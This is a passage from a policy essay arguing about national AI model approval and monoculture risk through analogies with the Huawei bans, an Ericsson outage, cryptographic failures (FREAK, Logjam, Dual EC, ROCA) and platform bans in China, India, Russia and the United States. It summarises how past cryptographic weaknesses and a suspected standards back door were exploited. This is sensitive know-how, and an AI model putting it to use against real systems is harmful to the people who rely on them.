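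There is little sign that new suppliers have won much business, although none of the available evidence measures their market share. City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m* reports that BT replaced Huawei's core with one from Ericsson, which soon carried about 90% of BT's 5G data. In the United States, replacement equipment has become harder to get, which suggests that supply is still tight. European governments have tied their timetable to the availability of alternatives, which they would have less reason to do if alternatives were plentiful.

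### The certificate that expired

A fault in software from Ericsson, a trusted supplier, had already caused failures in several countries at once. On 6 December 2018, a security certificate expired in the software, which manages phones' connections as they move. A certificate is a digital credential valid only until a set date, and Ericsson had written this one into the program. The software stopped working at 4:30 a.m. in Britain, where the operator O2 used it.

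Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019) reports that the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of other companies that used its network. In Japan, SoftBank's Ericsson switches failed nine minutes after O2's software. The Japan Times' *Ericsson boss apologizes faulty software behind huge SoftBank service disruption* (2018) reports that people there could not call the fire brigade or an ambulance for more than four hours.

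Ericsson told SoftBank that the same software had failed simultaneously at operators in 11 countries, according to SoftBank's *Apology for mobile communication service troubles* (2018). The measurement company OpenSignal examined hundreds of networks and found sudden, significant drops in 4G service at three: O2, SoftBank and Vietnam's Mobifone (*Multiple operators across the globe hit simultaneously by Ericsson network outage*, 2018). Other operators may have had smaller problems that this method didn't detect.

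The number of people affected worldwide is uncertain. *SoftBank mobile services disrupted ahead of bumper IPO, shares drop* (Nussey, 2018) reported that SoftBank had 40 million mobile users, but described disruption in only some parts of Japan. SoftBank was still investigating how many users were affected when it apologized. Adding its 40 million users to O2's 25 million could therefore greatly exaggerate the total.

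A ban based on nationality would not have prevented this failure, since Ericsson is Swedish and Western governments trust it. Ofcom found that O2 had tested the software rigorously but did not know about the certificate, and could not feasibly have done more to prevent the outage. The software had already been running at SoftBank for nine months. Even millions of ordinary test calls would not have revealed the fault, because it depended on the date.

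SoftBank recovered by going back to an older version of the software. Hospitals that rely on an AI model could also keep its previous version ready, though this helps only if the older version lacks the fault. Extra traffic overloaded the 3G network that SoftBank used as a fallback. A second AI provider could fail in the same way if millions of people switched to it at once.

O2 was the only British operator where OpenSignal found a sudden drop. BT has since moved to an Ericsson core, so if O2 still relies on Ericsson's software, a similar fault could now disable two of the country's largest networks at the same time. Removing Huawei may have reduced the danger from China but made accidental failures more likely to affect several networks at once.

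### Where AI is different

Most companies can replace an AI model much faster than a carrier can replace a mobile network, because carriers have to send workers to their sites, sometimes in bad weather. The slowest switch DoorDash described, at six months, is still short compared with the American removal programme. A government can therefore reasonably wait longer for evidence against a foreign model than against network equipment, provided that important services practise switching models.

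Weights are also easy to copy. A ban on Huawei stops new base stations from arriving, but people can keep sharing a banned model's weights, so a model ban is harder to enforce. However, a country can gain new AI suppliers faster than new telecoms suppliers, because small companies can build on open weights. Models built this way, such as Russia's Qwen-based ones, may each retain a fault from the original. Someone then has to find and fix it in every model, as with the scattered copies of OpenSSL in Huawei's software.

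Moreover, network equipment transmits a call in the same way whether the callers praise or criticise the government, so British users did not lose access to any point of view when BT replaced Huawei's equipment in its core network with Ericsson's. Banning a foreign chatbot can remove answers that domestic ones refuse to give, a loss that Britain did not have to consider when it banned Huawei.

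## Cryptography: national rules, shared standards and common faults

Governments that excluded Huawei decided which companies could sell network equipment. In cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, governments have often chosen the technology itself. Millions of people then relied on one cipher, one program or one make of chip, much as citizens restricted to approved AI models may rely on only a few.

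### South Korea's domestic cipher

In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Browsers distributed outside the United States could use keys of only 40 bits, and later 56. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. The Korean government responded by funding its own cipher, SEED, which a state agency developed in 1998 with 128-bit keys (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011, *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*).

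SEED gave Koreans much stronger encryption than American companies could sell them, but browsers didn't support it, so banks had to give every customer an extra program. They built these programs with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a web page run software on a Windows computer, because most Koreans used Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The law also required state-regulated digital certificates for online banking, and the software that handled them used ActiveX too. Since ActiveX worked only in Internet Explorer, people with a Mac or the Firefox browser couldn't bank online. Around 2010, Internet Explorer still had more than 90% of the Korean market, while about half of users in the United States and Europe had switched to other browsers.

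The policy was meant to free Korea from American limits, but it had tied the country to Microsoft's browser. Kim (2010) reported in *Online banking wiggles out of Microsoft chokehold* that the programs banks and online shops relied on stopped working properly when Microsoft released Windows Vista in 2007. The original reason for SEED had largely gone by then, because Washington had relaxed its export rules in 2000.

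Governments that want domestic AI models because the United States cut off access to Fable 5 are reacting to similar pressure and could become similarly dependent. Three of Russia's four main developers have already built models on Alibaba's Qwen.

The Korean system also felt safer than it was. In January 2010, Kim, Huh and Anderson surveyed 401 volunteers, 80 of whom had used both Korean and foreign online banks. Fifty-six of the 80 preferred the foreign service, mostly because it was simpler or worked with ordinary web standards. The other 24 preferred the Korean one, most often because it felt more secure. But in a government survey, only 1.8% of certificate users kept their secret key on a protected device such as a smart card. The rest kept it on a hard disk or memory stick, where malicious software could copy it.

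Kim, Huh and Anderson wanted regulators to specify the outcome instead of the technology. If a bank has to reimburse customers for fraud, it can choose its own defences. An AI regulator could similarly make hospitals liable for wrong doses, whichever model they use. This wouldn't work as well for value choices, since people disagree about which answers are harmful.

### Nineteen vulnerabilities in software people had to install

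After a thief stole a bank customer's password in 2005, regulators made banks install more security software on customers' computers. The government ended the legal requirement in 2015, but most banks kept requiring the software. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) examined seven of these programs. The researchers tested them from outside, reverse-engineered their code and fed them malformed data, and found 19 vulnerabilities.

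Most of the trouble came from the basic design. Browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the computer because anyone can publish a malicious page. The banking programs ran outside that barrier and accepted commands from web pages, so malicious pages could sometimes send them commands too. Attackers could use programs meant to prevent keystroke recording to record what people typed. All seven programs also set the computer to trust their makers to vouch for any website. For one program, the researchers recovered the secret key used to do this. They could have used it to impersonate Google to anyone who had installed the program, even if they had since removed it.

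To find out how many people were exposed, the researchers surveyed 400 people matched to Korea's internet users by age and sex. Of the 378 who banked online, 97% had installed such software, and the others weren't sure. Of all 400 respondents, 59% said they didn't understand what the software did. The researchers also checked the computers of 48 volunteers and found an average of nine such programs on each. On 27 of the computers, at least one program dated from 2022 or earlier. Nearly all the volunteers were in their twenties, so the average may not hold for the whole country.

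Yun and colleagues began their study because North Korean hackers had already exploited flaws in these programs to break into 61 institutions in 2023. Hackers targeting Korean organisations knew in advance that most of the computers there would have these programs installed.

Repairs were slow because many websites depended on the faulty features. Some makers said they couldn't remove a dangerous function without breaking their customers' sites, so they limited access to it instead. One maker's first fix blocked the address used in the researchers' demonstration but left the flaw open to everyone else. Each bank or agency also distributed its own copy, and the available versions of one program dated from February 2019 to August 2023.

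The faults reported in the two Korean studies were in the software around SEED, and neither study reports a weakness in SEED itself. This suggests that an AI regulator should be careful about prescribing a particular filter or monitoring program for every model, because a fault in it would affect all of them even if the models differed. Repealing such a rule may not undo its effects. Ten years after the legal duty ended in Korea, 11 of 17 leading banks still refused to let customers log in without the software.

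### Export rules that weakened American websites

The American export limits also caused damage in the United States much later. SSL, the system that secured connections between browsers and websites, had to include an "export mode" with keys weak enough to break. When the government lifted the limits, software makers kept this mode because some older programs still needed it, according to Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015).

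In March 2015, researchers announced the FREAK attack, which exploited bugs in many browsers. An attacker who controlled the connection between a browser and a website could trick both into using export mode, although neither had asked for it. The attacker could then break the weak key in about seven hours on rented computers, for about $100. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that 36.7% of the web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export mode on the day of the announcement. The vulnerable sites included the public website of the National Security Agency (NSA), which had helped to shape the export limits.

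An extra option made people less safe here because the attacker could choose it. A backup protects people only if it is strong and they, or someone acting for them, decide when to use it. Similarly, a second AI model with weak safeguards gives criminals another model to exploit.

A few months later, a larger team announced Logjam, an attack on another part of the same system. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, explain how it exploits Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key while others listen:

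1. The computers agree on a large prime number *p* and another number *g*. Both are public.
2. One computer picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*. The other picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder for *gᵇ*.
3. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret. Both arrive at the remainder for *gᵃᵇ*, which an eavesdropper can't easily calculate without knowing *a* or *b*.

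Most of the computation needed to find *a* or *b* depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once per prime and reuse the result. Many servers used the same few primes, because generating good ones takes effort and sharing them seemed harmless. Among popular websites that still accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman, 92% used one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of preparation for each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about 70 seconds.

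Sharing a prime greatly reduces an attacker's work. At those speeds, breaking one connection to each of 1,000 servers would take about 19 years of preparation if every server had its own prime, but a week of preparation and another 19 hours if they all shared one.

In early 2015, the researchers also estimated what a government could do with 1024-bit primes, which were then in ordinary use. Preparing for a single prime would let it listen in on 18% of the most popular secure websites. Preparing for a second would let it listen in on 66% of one common type of virtual private network (VPN), which companies use to connect their offices, and 26% of the servers that administrators control remotely through SSH. Leaked NSA documents were consistent with such a break but didn't prove that it had happened.

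Adrian and colleagues saw no disadvantage in sharing a prime that is strong enough. The 512-bit primes were weak whether or not they were shared, but sharing made them much more worthwhile to attack. Likewise, if it takes a month to find a way around one AI model's safeguards, that work is far more useful to an attacker when the whole country uses the model.

### A standard with a suspected back door

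Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a method of generating them that the NSA promoted and the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, note that the international standards body ISO also adopted it, although the method was much slower than the alternatives and its numbers were less random.

The method uses two fixed constants, and the standard didn't explain how its designers had chosen them. In 2007, the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number relating one to the other. Anyone with that number could use a short run of output to predict everything that followed, including people's keys. Outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had kept such a number.

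RSA Security, an American company, still made the method the default in its widely used BSAFE software, and Microsoft and OpenSSL offered it as an option, according to *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the method the default, which RSA disputed. By then, documents leaked by Edward Snowden had convinced most cryptographers that the back door was real. NIST responded by withdrawing the standard, according to *The strange story of “Extended Random”*.

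Outside experts had therefore identified the danger six years before the withdrawal. Publishing a design helps only if someone with the power to change it listens to the critics. NIST had less reason to listen while it relied on advice from the NSA, which wanted to keep the standard.

In December 2015, the networking company Juniper announced that someone had inserted unauthorised code into the software of its NetScreen devices, which companies and governments use for VPNs. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that the intruder had replaced one of Dual EC's constants, which made it possible to decrypt VPN traffic just by eavesdropping. Juniper had said in 2013 that its devices were safe because they passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, but a programming error kept that generator from ever running.

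The change dated from 2012, and nobody has publicly proved who made it. The standard had already supplied the mechanism for a back door, so the intruder only had to replace a constant to control it. A government that required every approved AI model to contain hidden access for its own agencies would run the same risk. If a foreign agency found a way to use that access, it could get into every approved model in the country at once.

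### Estonia's identity cards

In August 2017, researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic warned Estonia about an accidental flaw in its national identity cards. Estonians use the cards to sign contracts, log in to their banks and vote online. A chip on each card holds a secret key for RSA, a method based on multiplying two large prime numbers. The product is public, so the key is secure only if nobody can work out the two primes from it.

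The chip's manufacturer, the German company Infineon, had written a software library that generated primes quickly by choosing them from a small set that followed a pattern. An attacker could therefore work out the secret primes from their public product, at an estimated cost of tens of thousands of dollars per card. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. Other countries' identity cards and the security chips in many laptops used the same library.

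The library had passed official security certification, but the certifiers hadn't noticed the pattern in its primes. Outside researchers found it by studying large numbers of public keys. RSA itself was sound, and keys from other companies' software were safe. The fault was in one company's implementation of RSA, which Estonia's cards shared.

Luckily, the chips could also use elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and was unaffected by the faulty code. Estonia took its directory of public keys offline, wrote an update and suspended the old certificates on 3 November 2017. People could switch their cards to the other method from a home computer or at a government office. So many tried at once that the government had to give priority to doctors and officials. Without the second method, it would have had to replace 750,000 cards.

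This rescue required a different method that people already had. It didn't require a second supplier, since both methods ran on the same Infineon chip. A health service that wants similar protection could keep a second AI model installed and tested, and should choose one with a different base model and different training data. Two models built on Qwen by different companies could share the same faults, like two RSA keys from the same faulty library.

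### One cipher for almost everyone

Uniformity is not always dangerous. Phones, banks, browsers and armies nearly all use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which has remained secure since 2001.

NIST chose AES through an open contest that began in 1997. Teams from several countries entered 15 ciphers, published their designs and spent about two years looking for weaknesses in one another's work. In 2000, NIST picked a Belgian entry, Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists that included ciphers from IBM and RSA. In 2003, the NSA approved AES for top-secret information. US officials didn't have to trust the foreign designers because anyone could check the cipher.

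Researchers are still attacking AES. In July 2026, an Anthropic model improved the best known attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds of scrambling to seven, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). The attack requires the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages of the attacker's choosing, and it does not come close to breaking the full cipher.

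South Korea's scheme for certifying encryption in the public sector covered domestic ciphers such as SEED and historically excluded AES, according to the Korean website lawwin.co.kr. Officials could therefore use a domestic cipher in place of AES, which far more people had tested. A domestic preference can do harm even if it introduces no faults, because it can separate a country from the experts who would find existing ones.

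The AES specification defines the exact output for every input, so separate teams can write their own versions and check them against published examples. If one team makes a mistake like Infineon's, the fault stays in that team's products. AI models lack this advantage because their weights can't be rewritten from a specification. Everyone who uses Qwen uses the same weights or an adaptation of them, including any faults.

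### A backup on different mathematics

A sufficiently large quantum computer would use the same algorithm to break both RSA and the elliptic-curve method that saved Estonia's cards. The differences between the two methods protected the cards from Infineon's mistake but wouldn't protect them from this attack, so whether two systems are independent depends on the threat.

NIST therefore ran another open contest for methods that should withstand quantum computers. Some entries failed during the contest. In 2022, researchers broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. In August 2024, NIST published ML-KEM as its main standard for agreeing on secret keys. Its security depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, being hard to solve.

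In March 2025, NIST chose a second method, HQC, as a backup in case someone found a weakness in lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM. HQC relies on error-correcting codes, normally used to repair garbled transmissions. It needs more computing power and longer messages than ML-KEM, which NIST still recommended for general use. NIST accepted these drawbacks because HQC was unlikely to share ML-KEM's faults. By the logic of the effective number of models, a backup is worth having because of this low correlation.

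Twenty months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic published lattice results that its unreleased Claude models had found (Otto, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026). The most important is a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of structured lattice ML-KEM uses. A group of cryptographers who had seen the work two weeks earlier published their verdict the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

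The attack doesn't threaten anyone's data today. Let *n* be the size of each structured component and *k* the number of components. If *k* stays fixed, the attack's running time grows as *n* to the power of a multiple of log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM fixes *n* at 256 and increases *k* to become more secure. Against its smallest version, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer, and even those are infeasible. Ryan (2026) agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

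On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the recent research and remained confident in its standards. NIST has an interest in defending its own choices, but the outside cryptographers had also concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. They advised continuing the move to the new standards because delay would leave people with older methods that a quantum computer could break much more easily. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the NSA in urging a fast move.

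The results support NIST's decision to choose a backup. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though it doesn't know whether the improved attack will be able to break ML-KEM. HQC doesn't use lattices, so the attack in its current form doesn't apply to it. But one backup may not be enough, and it may not be ready in time. NIST expected to finish the HQC standard only in 2027, so HQC wouldn't have been ready to replace ML-KEM if the attack had been practical.

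In August 2026, researchers also published a result against Classic McEliece, which, like HQC, is based on error-correcting codes. Keyfactor, a security company, says that part of the work has no immediate implications for Classic McEliece's security, and HQC uses codes differently. But AI models can now search for weaknesses in many kinds of mathematics at once, and a technique that weakens two of them would undo the benefit of having both.

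CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more methods with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. It encourages combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. It also recommends building systems that let people replace one method quickly, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) treats as a goal in its own right.

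### How AI approval compares

These cases suggest that relying on one design is safer if experts chose it in an open contest, anyone can examine it, and an alternative with a different design is ready. AES and ML-KEM both met the first two conditions, and ML-KEM will have HQC as a backup. Korea's banking software met neither, and its users had no other way to bank online. The cases show how these failures happened, but they are too few and too famous to show how often uniform systems fail.

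| | Open contest | Public examination | Different alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No, each service takes the same test | Partly, since the standard and many models' weights are public | Foreign weights for private or internal use, but no foreign chatbots for the public |
| Russia, under the draft rules | No, one institute compares models with reference answers | Partly, since the institute would publish its questions | Foreign models, except in sectors that the government reserves |
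| US federal purchasing | No, agencies set conditions for suppliers | Partly, through documents that developers provide | Any model outside government work |

None of the three has anything like the AES contest, in which rivals tried to break one another's entries before the government chose. A regulator could organise one for faults that people can check, such as wrong drug doses or insecure code. It could invite teams to look for these faults in each candidate model's answers, pay them for what they find and publish the results. The contest couldn't choose a model's values, because people don't agree on what a model should tell a dying patient's family in the way that cryptographers agree on what it means to break a cipher.

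Public examination of AI models is more advanced than the table might suggest. Anyone can download Qwen, so Yang and colleagues could measure its pro-government slant. Outsiders can't examine the weights of leading American models in the same way. But the Chinese authorities have no reason to correct a slant that their own test rewards. NIST similarly left Dual EC in place for years after the 2007 warning. When a regulator wants a fault to remain, finding it helps only if people can use something else.

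Access to a different model is therefore the most important condition for value choices, and strict approval regimes are the most likely to remove it. It is also the easiest condition to meet. A government could require domestic models for everyday official work and still keep a tested foreign open-weight model ready on its own computers, as Estonia had a second method on its cards. It could also let citizens consult foreign models at home. The alternative would need safeguards as strong as those of the approved models, or it could become the weak option that attackers look for, as export mode did.

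## Platform bans: what users and markets did afterwards

A government that requires domestic models for official work can still let citizens consult foreign ones at home. That access protects people only if they use it. China has blocked foreign websites for many years, and India, Russia and the United States have acted against popular foreign apps since 2020. These cases show how people respond when a government takes a service away, and one experiment tested what happens when they get it back.

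### Free access that few students used

For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing a way around the "Great Firewall", the system that blocks foreign websites in China. In November 2015, they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities. They set aside 331 who already had software for getting past the firewall and randomly chose about two thirds of the other 1,476 to receive a free 18-month subscription to such software, worth $25 a month.

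The researchers also encouraged about two thirds of the students, some with the software and some without, to read foreign news. For two months, they sent these students newsletters about blocked news sites. Over the next two months, they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition.

Access alone changed very little. Only 55% of the students who got the software without encouragement activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming subscription activated theirs within a week. Fewer than 5% of the software's active users regularly read foreign news, and active users spent more of their time on sites such as Google and YouTube.

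The newsletters had little effect on reading, but the quizzes increased it. Students with encouragement and working software read the New York Times for an average of 5.6 minutes a week during the quiz period, and the increase lasted after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it. Chen and Yang think students had underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. Fear is less likely to have kept them from reading it earlier, because a $2.50 payment would hardly have overcome that fear.

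By the final survey in April 2017, students given both access and encouragement differed from the others in what they knew and believed.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to seven questions about recent censored events | 0.9 more |
| Trust in the central government, from 0 to 10 | 1.58 points lower |
| Satisfaction with the government's economic performance, from 0 to 10 | 1.25 points lower |
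| Forecast of China's economic growth in 2017 | 0.9 percentage points lower |
| Plans to apply to a graduate school abroad | 13.5 percentage points more common, from a base of 21.1% |

The students with a second source were no more likely to report joining protests, and their beliefs didn't always become more accurate. They expected the Shanghai share index to end 2017 at about 3,046, some 317 points below the other students' forecast. It closed at 3,307, closer to the other students' forecast. The second source made these students doubt the official account, which is useful when the account is wrong but can also mislead people.

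About 24% of the recruits dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in each group. Most participants attended one elite university, so the effects may differ among other people. The information spread slowly. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

These results are discouraging for a country whose citizens have known only approved models. Someone who has never seen a different answer has little reason to suspect that the approved one leaves anything out. China's filing rules already allow people to run foreign open-weight models at home, but few are likely to do so for their political answers. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. A school could have pupils ask a domestic and a foreign model the same history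 question, but a government that wrote its approval test to keep out the foreign answer is unlikely to encourage this.

Access to a foreign chatbot might still expose people to more censored information than access to foreign news sites did. A student who uses the chatbot for programming can also ask it about Tiananmen, without first learning which newspaper to visit.

### The day China blocked Instagram

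On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. To study what users did next, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. Their sample contained an average of 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 afterwards, or 53% as many. Anyone still posting from the mainland had to get past China's firewall.

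Many of these people seem to have acquired a way around the firewall overnight. VPN Express, an app for this purpose, rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China in one day. New Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped by more than 600%, although the firewall had blocked Twitter since 2009. Twitter use did not jump similarly in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square, also rose, though those figures cover readers worldwide.

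Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". People wanted to keep using Instagram, and the tool that let them do so also gave them access to everything else the firewall blocked. Few had a political motive at first. Almost 80% of the accounts that new Twitter users followed first belonged to entertainers, artists or sports figures. But by their second day, the new users were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users.

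Some of the effect lasted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many people who had joined Twitter in the week of the block discussed his death as would be expected from a normal week's sign-ups. About six times the usual number had joined that week, so the block enlarged the politically active group even though each newcomer was roughly half as likely as an ordinary user to discuss his death.

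The sample may overrepresent keen users, since it consists of people who tag their location. The block also achieved its immediate aim, as nearly half of the Instagram users in the sample disappeared.

### Losing a service and never having had it

The two studies are consistent if habit explains much of the difference. Instagram's users had friends and photographs on the service and knew what they had lost. Most of Chen and Yang's students had never read the New York Times, so they didn't miss it. The studies covered different people, years and services, so this comparison is only suggestive. Within the experiment, though, paying students to read for a few weeks created a demand that free access alone had not.

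A ban on a popular foreign chatbot may have little effect at first and more later. Suppose 20% of adults use the chatbot and half of them find a way around the ban. If a fifth of the remaining users give up each year and nobody replaces them, the share falls from 10% of adults to about 3% in five years. Young people who never used the chatbot would have no habit to keep up. A study of the ban's first month could therefore badly underestimate how much the ban will eventually narrow people's choice.

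Governments can also avoid the initial rush by restricting a service gradually. Hobbs and Roberts note that China slowed Google's services for years before blocking them outright in 2014, which may have given people time to leave gradually. They expect the gateway effect to be strongest when a block is sudden, substitutes are poor and punishment is unlikely. A government that slowly made foreign models less reliable while domestic ones improved would avoid the first two conditions. Russia's AI law could work similarly, with its transition to 2032 for foreign models already used in reserved sectors.

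### Who gained in India, Russia and the United States

| Country | Government action | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| India | Banned Chinese apps but allowed American ones | Instagram and YouTube |
| Russia | Restricted foreign messengers and promoted a domestic one | The domestic messenger, MAX |
| United States | Required a Chinese company to give up control of its app | American-led investors |

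India banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020 after a border clash with China. TikTok had 200 million users there, and the government banned more than 50 other Chinese apps with it, according to TIME's *What Happened When India Banned TikTok*. Indian companies rushed to build replacements. Some, including Moj, Josh and Roposo, raised money from investors, but ISAS, a research institute at the National University of Singapore, concluded in 2023 that none had succeeded. Instagram and YouTube gained the most from the ban.

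The best measurements come from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which had an interest in the result because it wanted to show in an American antitrust case that TikTok competed with its apps. Its expert, the economist John List, compared India with a weighted average of other countries that had matched India's usage before the ban. Nine months after the ban, time spent on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and about 25% in the comparison group. Time spent on Facebook had risen by more than 60% in India and had not changed in the comparison group. These figures don't give market shares, but they show that one foreign company gained a lot of users' time after the government excluded another.

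Many performers couldn't take their audiences to other platforms. Sahil Kumar, who posted folk dances, had more than 1.5 million followers on TikTok but only 94,000 on Instagram four years after India's ban, according to South China Morning Post's *India’s influencers still struggle 4 years after TikTok ban*. ISAS found that people in villages and small towns lost popularity they couldn't regain elsewhere. Mazumdar, who studied Indian creators, cites a 2021 magazine headline saying that Instagram had "erased working-class creators". In *Regulating Social Media* (2025), a survey about Nepal's TikTok ban, many participants thought Facebook and Instagram filled much the same role, but one complained that small creators "have been lost from the digital world".

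The same content was therefore available in principle, but some speakers reached fewer people. Counting the surviving apps would not have shown this loss. TIME also reports that, according to digital rights activists, the Indian government later used the ban as a precedent for action against other platforms.

Russia put much more pressure on people to use a domestic replacement. It began restricting calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, and since September 2025 it has required new phones to come with MAX, a messenger from the Russian company VK. In June 2026, 86.2 million people over the age of 12 used MAX at least once, more than used Telegram, according to data from the research company Mediascope reported in *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России* ("Max overtakes Telegram in reach to become Russia's most popular messenger"; Проскура, 2026).

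MAX's own numbers are higher. Ведомости reported the company's figure of more than 90 million daily users in October (*Ежедневная аудитория Max превысила 90 млн пользователей*, 2026; "Max's daily audience passes 90 million users"). Монахова, in *Ежедневная аудитория MAX превысила 90 млн пользователей*, adds that more than 140 million people had installed the app, 11.5 million of them outside Russia. Installations are a poor measure of how much people rely on an app, particularly when it is preinstalled on their phones.

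Foreign messengers lost users in Russia but did not disappear. WhatsApp's monthly audience on Android phones fell by 30% over the year, according to Sostav.ru's *WhatsApp впервые за год нарастил аудиторию в России* (2026) ("WhatsApp gains users in Russia for the first time in a year"). The audiences of both WhatsApp and Telegram have recently begun to grow again, according to CNews's *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) ("WhatsApp's Russian user numbers jump for the first time since the blocks began"). People will evidently put up with considerable trouble to keep a service where they already have their contacts.

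MAX and Telegram together carried 692 million of the 1.42 billion messages that people posted on social media in September 2026, or 49%, according to Сергеева (2026), in *Max и Telegram стали крупнейшими источниками публикаций в соцмедиа* ("Max and Telegram become the largest sources of social media posts"). If users eventually gave up on Telegram, much more of Russian public discussion could move to MAX, which the state promotes.

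The United States tried to change TikTok's owner instead of removing the app. Under a 2024 law, TikTok would lose access to American app stores and hosting unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, citing the risk that China could collect data about Americans. TikTok then went offline for about half a day. Compared with earlier weekends, Americans spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram during the shutdown, depending on the measurement, and 10% to 12% more on Facebook.

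The brief shutdown also raised advertising prices on Facebook and Instagram, according to a working paper described by ProMarket. Small businesses suffered most because they were less able to switch. Companies that build on Chinese open-weight models could face a similar rise in costs if a ban left them with a few American suppliers.

President Trump delayed enforcement of the law, and in January 2026 a joint venture led by American investors took control of TikTok's US service. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, keep the algorithm in Oracle's cloud, and make its own moderation decisions. Within days, some users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of the Trump administration. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre.

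Neither the complaints nor the company's explanation shows whether the new owners changed what people see. Researchers could test this by creating matched accounts, giving them the same viewing history and comparing their recommendations with records from before the transfer. Users kept the app and creators kept their followers, so the transfer avoided the losses that Indian creators suffered. But it put TikTok's moderation under owners who, like TikTok's largest American rivals, depend on the US government's goodwill.

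### What carries over to AI models

India's experience suggests that a ban on foreign models may not quickly produce domestic ones. Indian developers attracted investment, and an enormous number of users were looking for a substitute, but most of them went to American companies. If a country with weak domestic developers banned only Chinese models, its citizens would probably turn to American models. If it banned American models too, domestic developers might succeed, as MAX did, but its citizens would have fewer alternatives.

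A ban probably concentrates the market for social platforms more than it would the market for chatbots. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* describes an experiment with 900 active American TikTok users aged 18 to 27. These users valued other apps more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they left alone.

An app's value to one person can be modeled as *a* + *bs*, where *a* is its value without friends, *s* is the share of the person's friends who use it, and *b* is how much their presence matters. When one person leaves TikTok, *s* stays the same on Instagram, but when a ban moves all the friends there, *s* rises and Instagram becomes attractive even to people who preferred another app. For a chatbot, *b* is close to zero, because an answer about a tax form doesn't improve when friends use the same model. People can also change chatbots without losing an audience, so several approved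 models could survive where only one or two social platforms would.

In another way, losing a model can do more damage than losing a platform. A platform carries many people's views, so someone who moves from TikTok to Instagram may still find a historian who disagrees with the government. A chatbot usually answers the way its developer chose, so everyone who switches to a domestic model gets that developer's value choices on every subject. Switching again may not help if all the approved models refuse the same questions.

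Downloaded weights are harder to block than an app, but small obstacles stop most people from using even what they could obtain. Before the Instagram block, Hobbs and Roberts estimated that about 0.026% of mainland China's internet users posted on Twitter on a given day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, even though VPNs were fairly cheap at the time. Running a capable model at home takes more money and skill than using a VPN, so copied weights can be widespread in a country where nearly everyone uses the approved app.

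Companies are more likely than households to use those copies, as Russian developers have done with Qwen. Citizens could then lose access to the foreign model's different answers but still be exposed to its hidden faults.

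## Whether approval bodies and auditors stay independent

Few people compare models themselves, so most rely on officials and auditors to find faults. The fourth premise of the monoculture argument is that these officials and auditors lose their independence. This can happen if a regulator depends on the companies it regulates, a government uses the approval test to shape opinions, or auditors rely on models with the same blind spots as those being tested.

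### Regulators who need their developers

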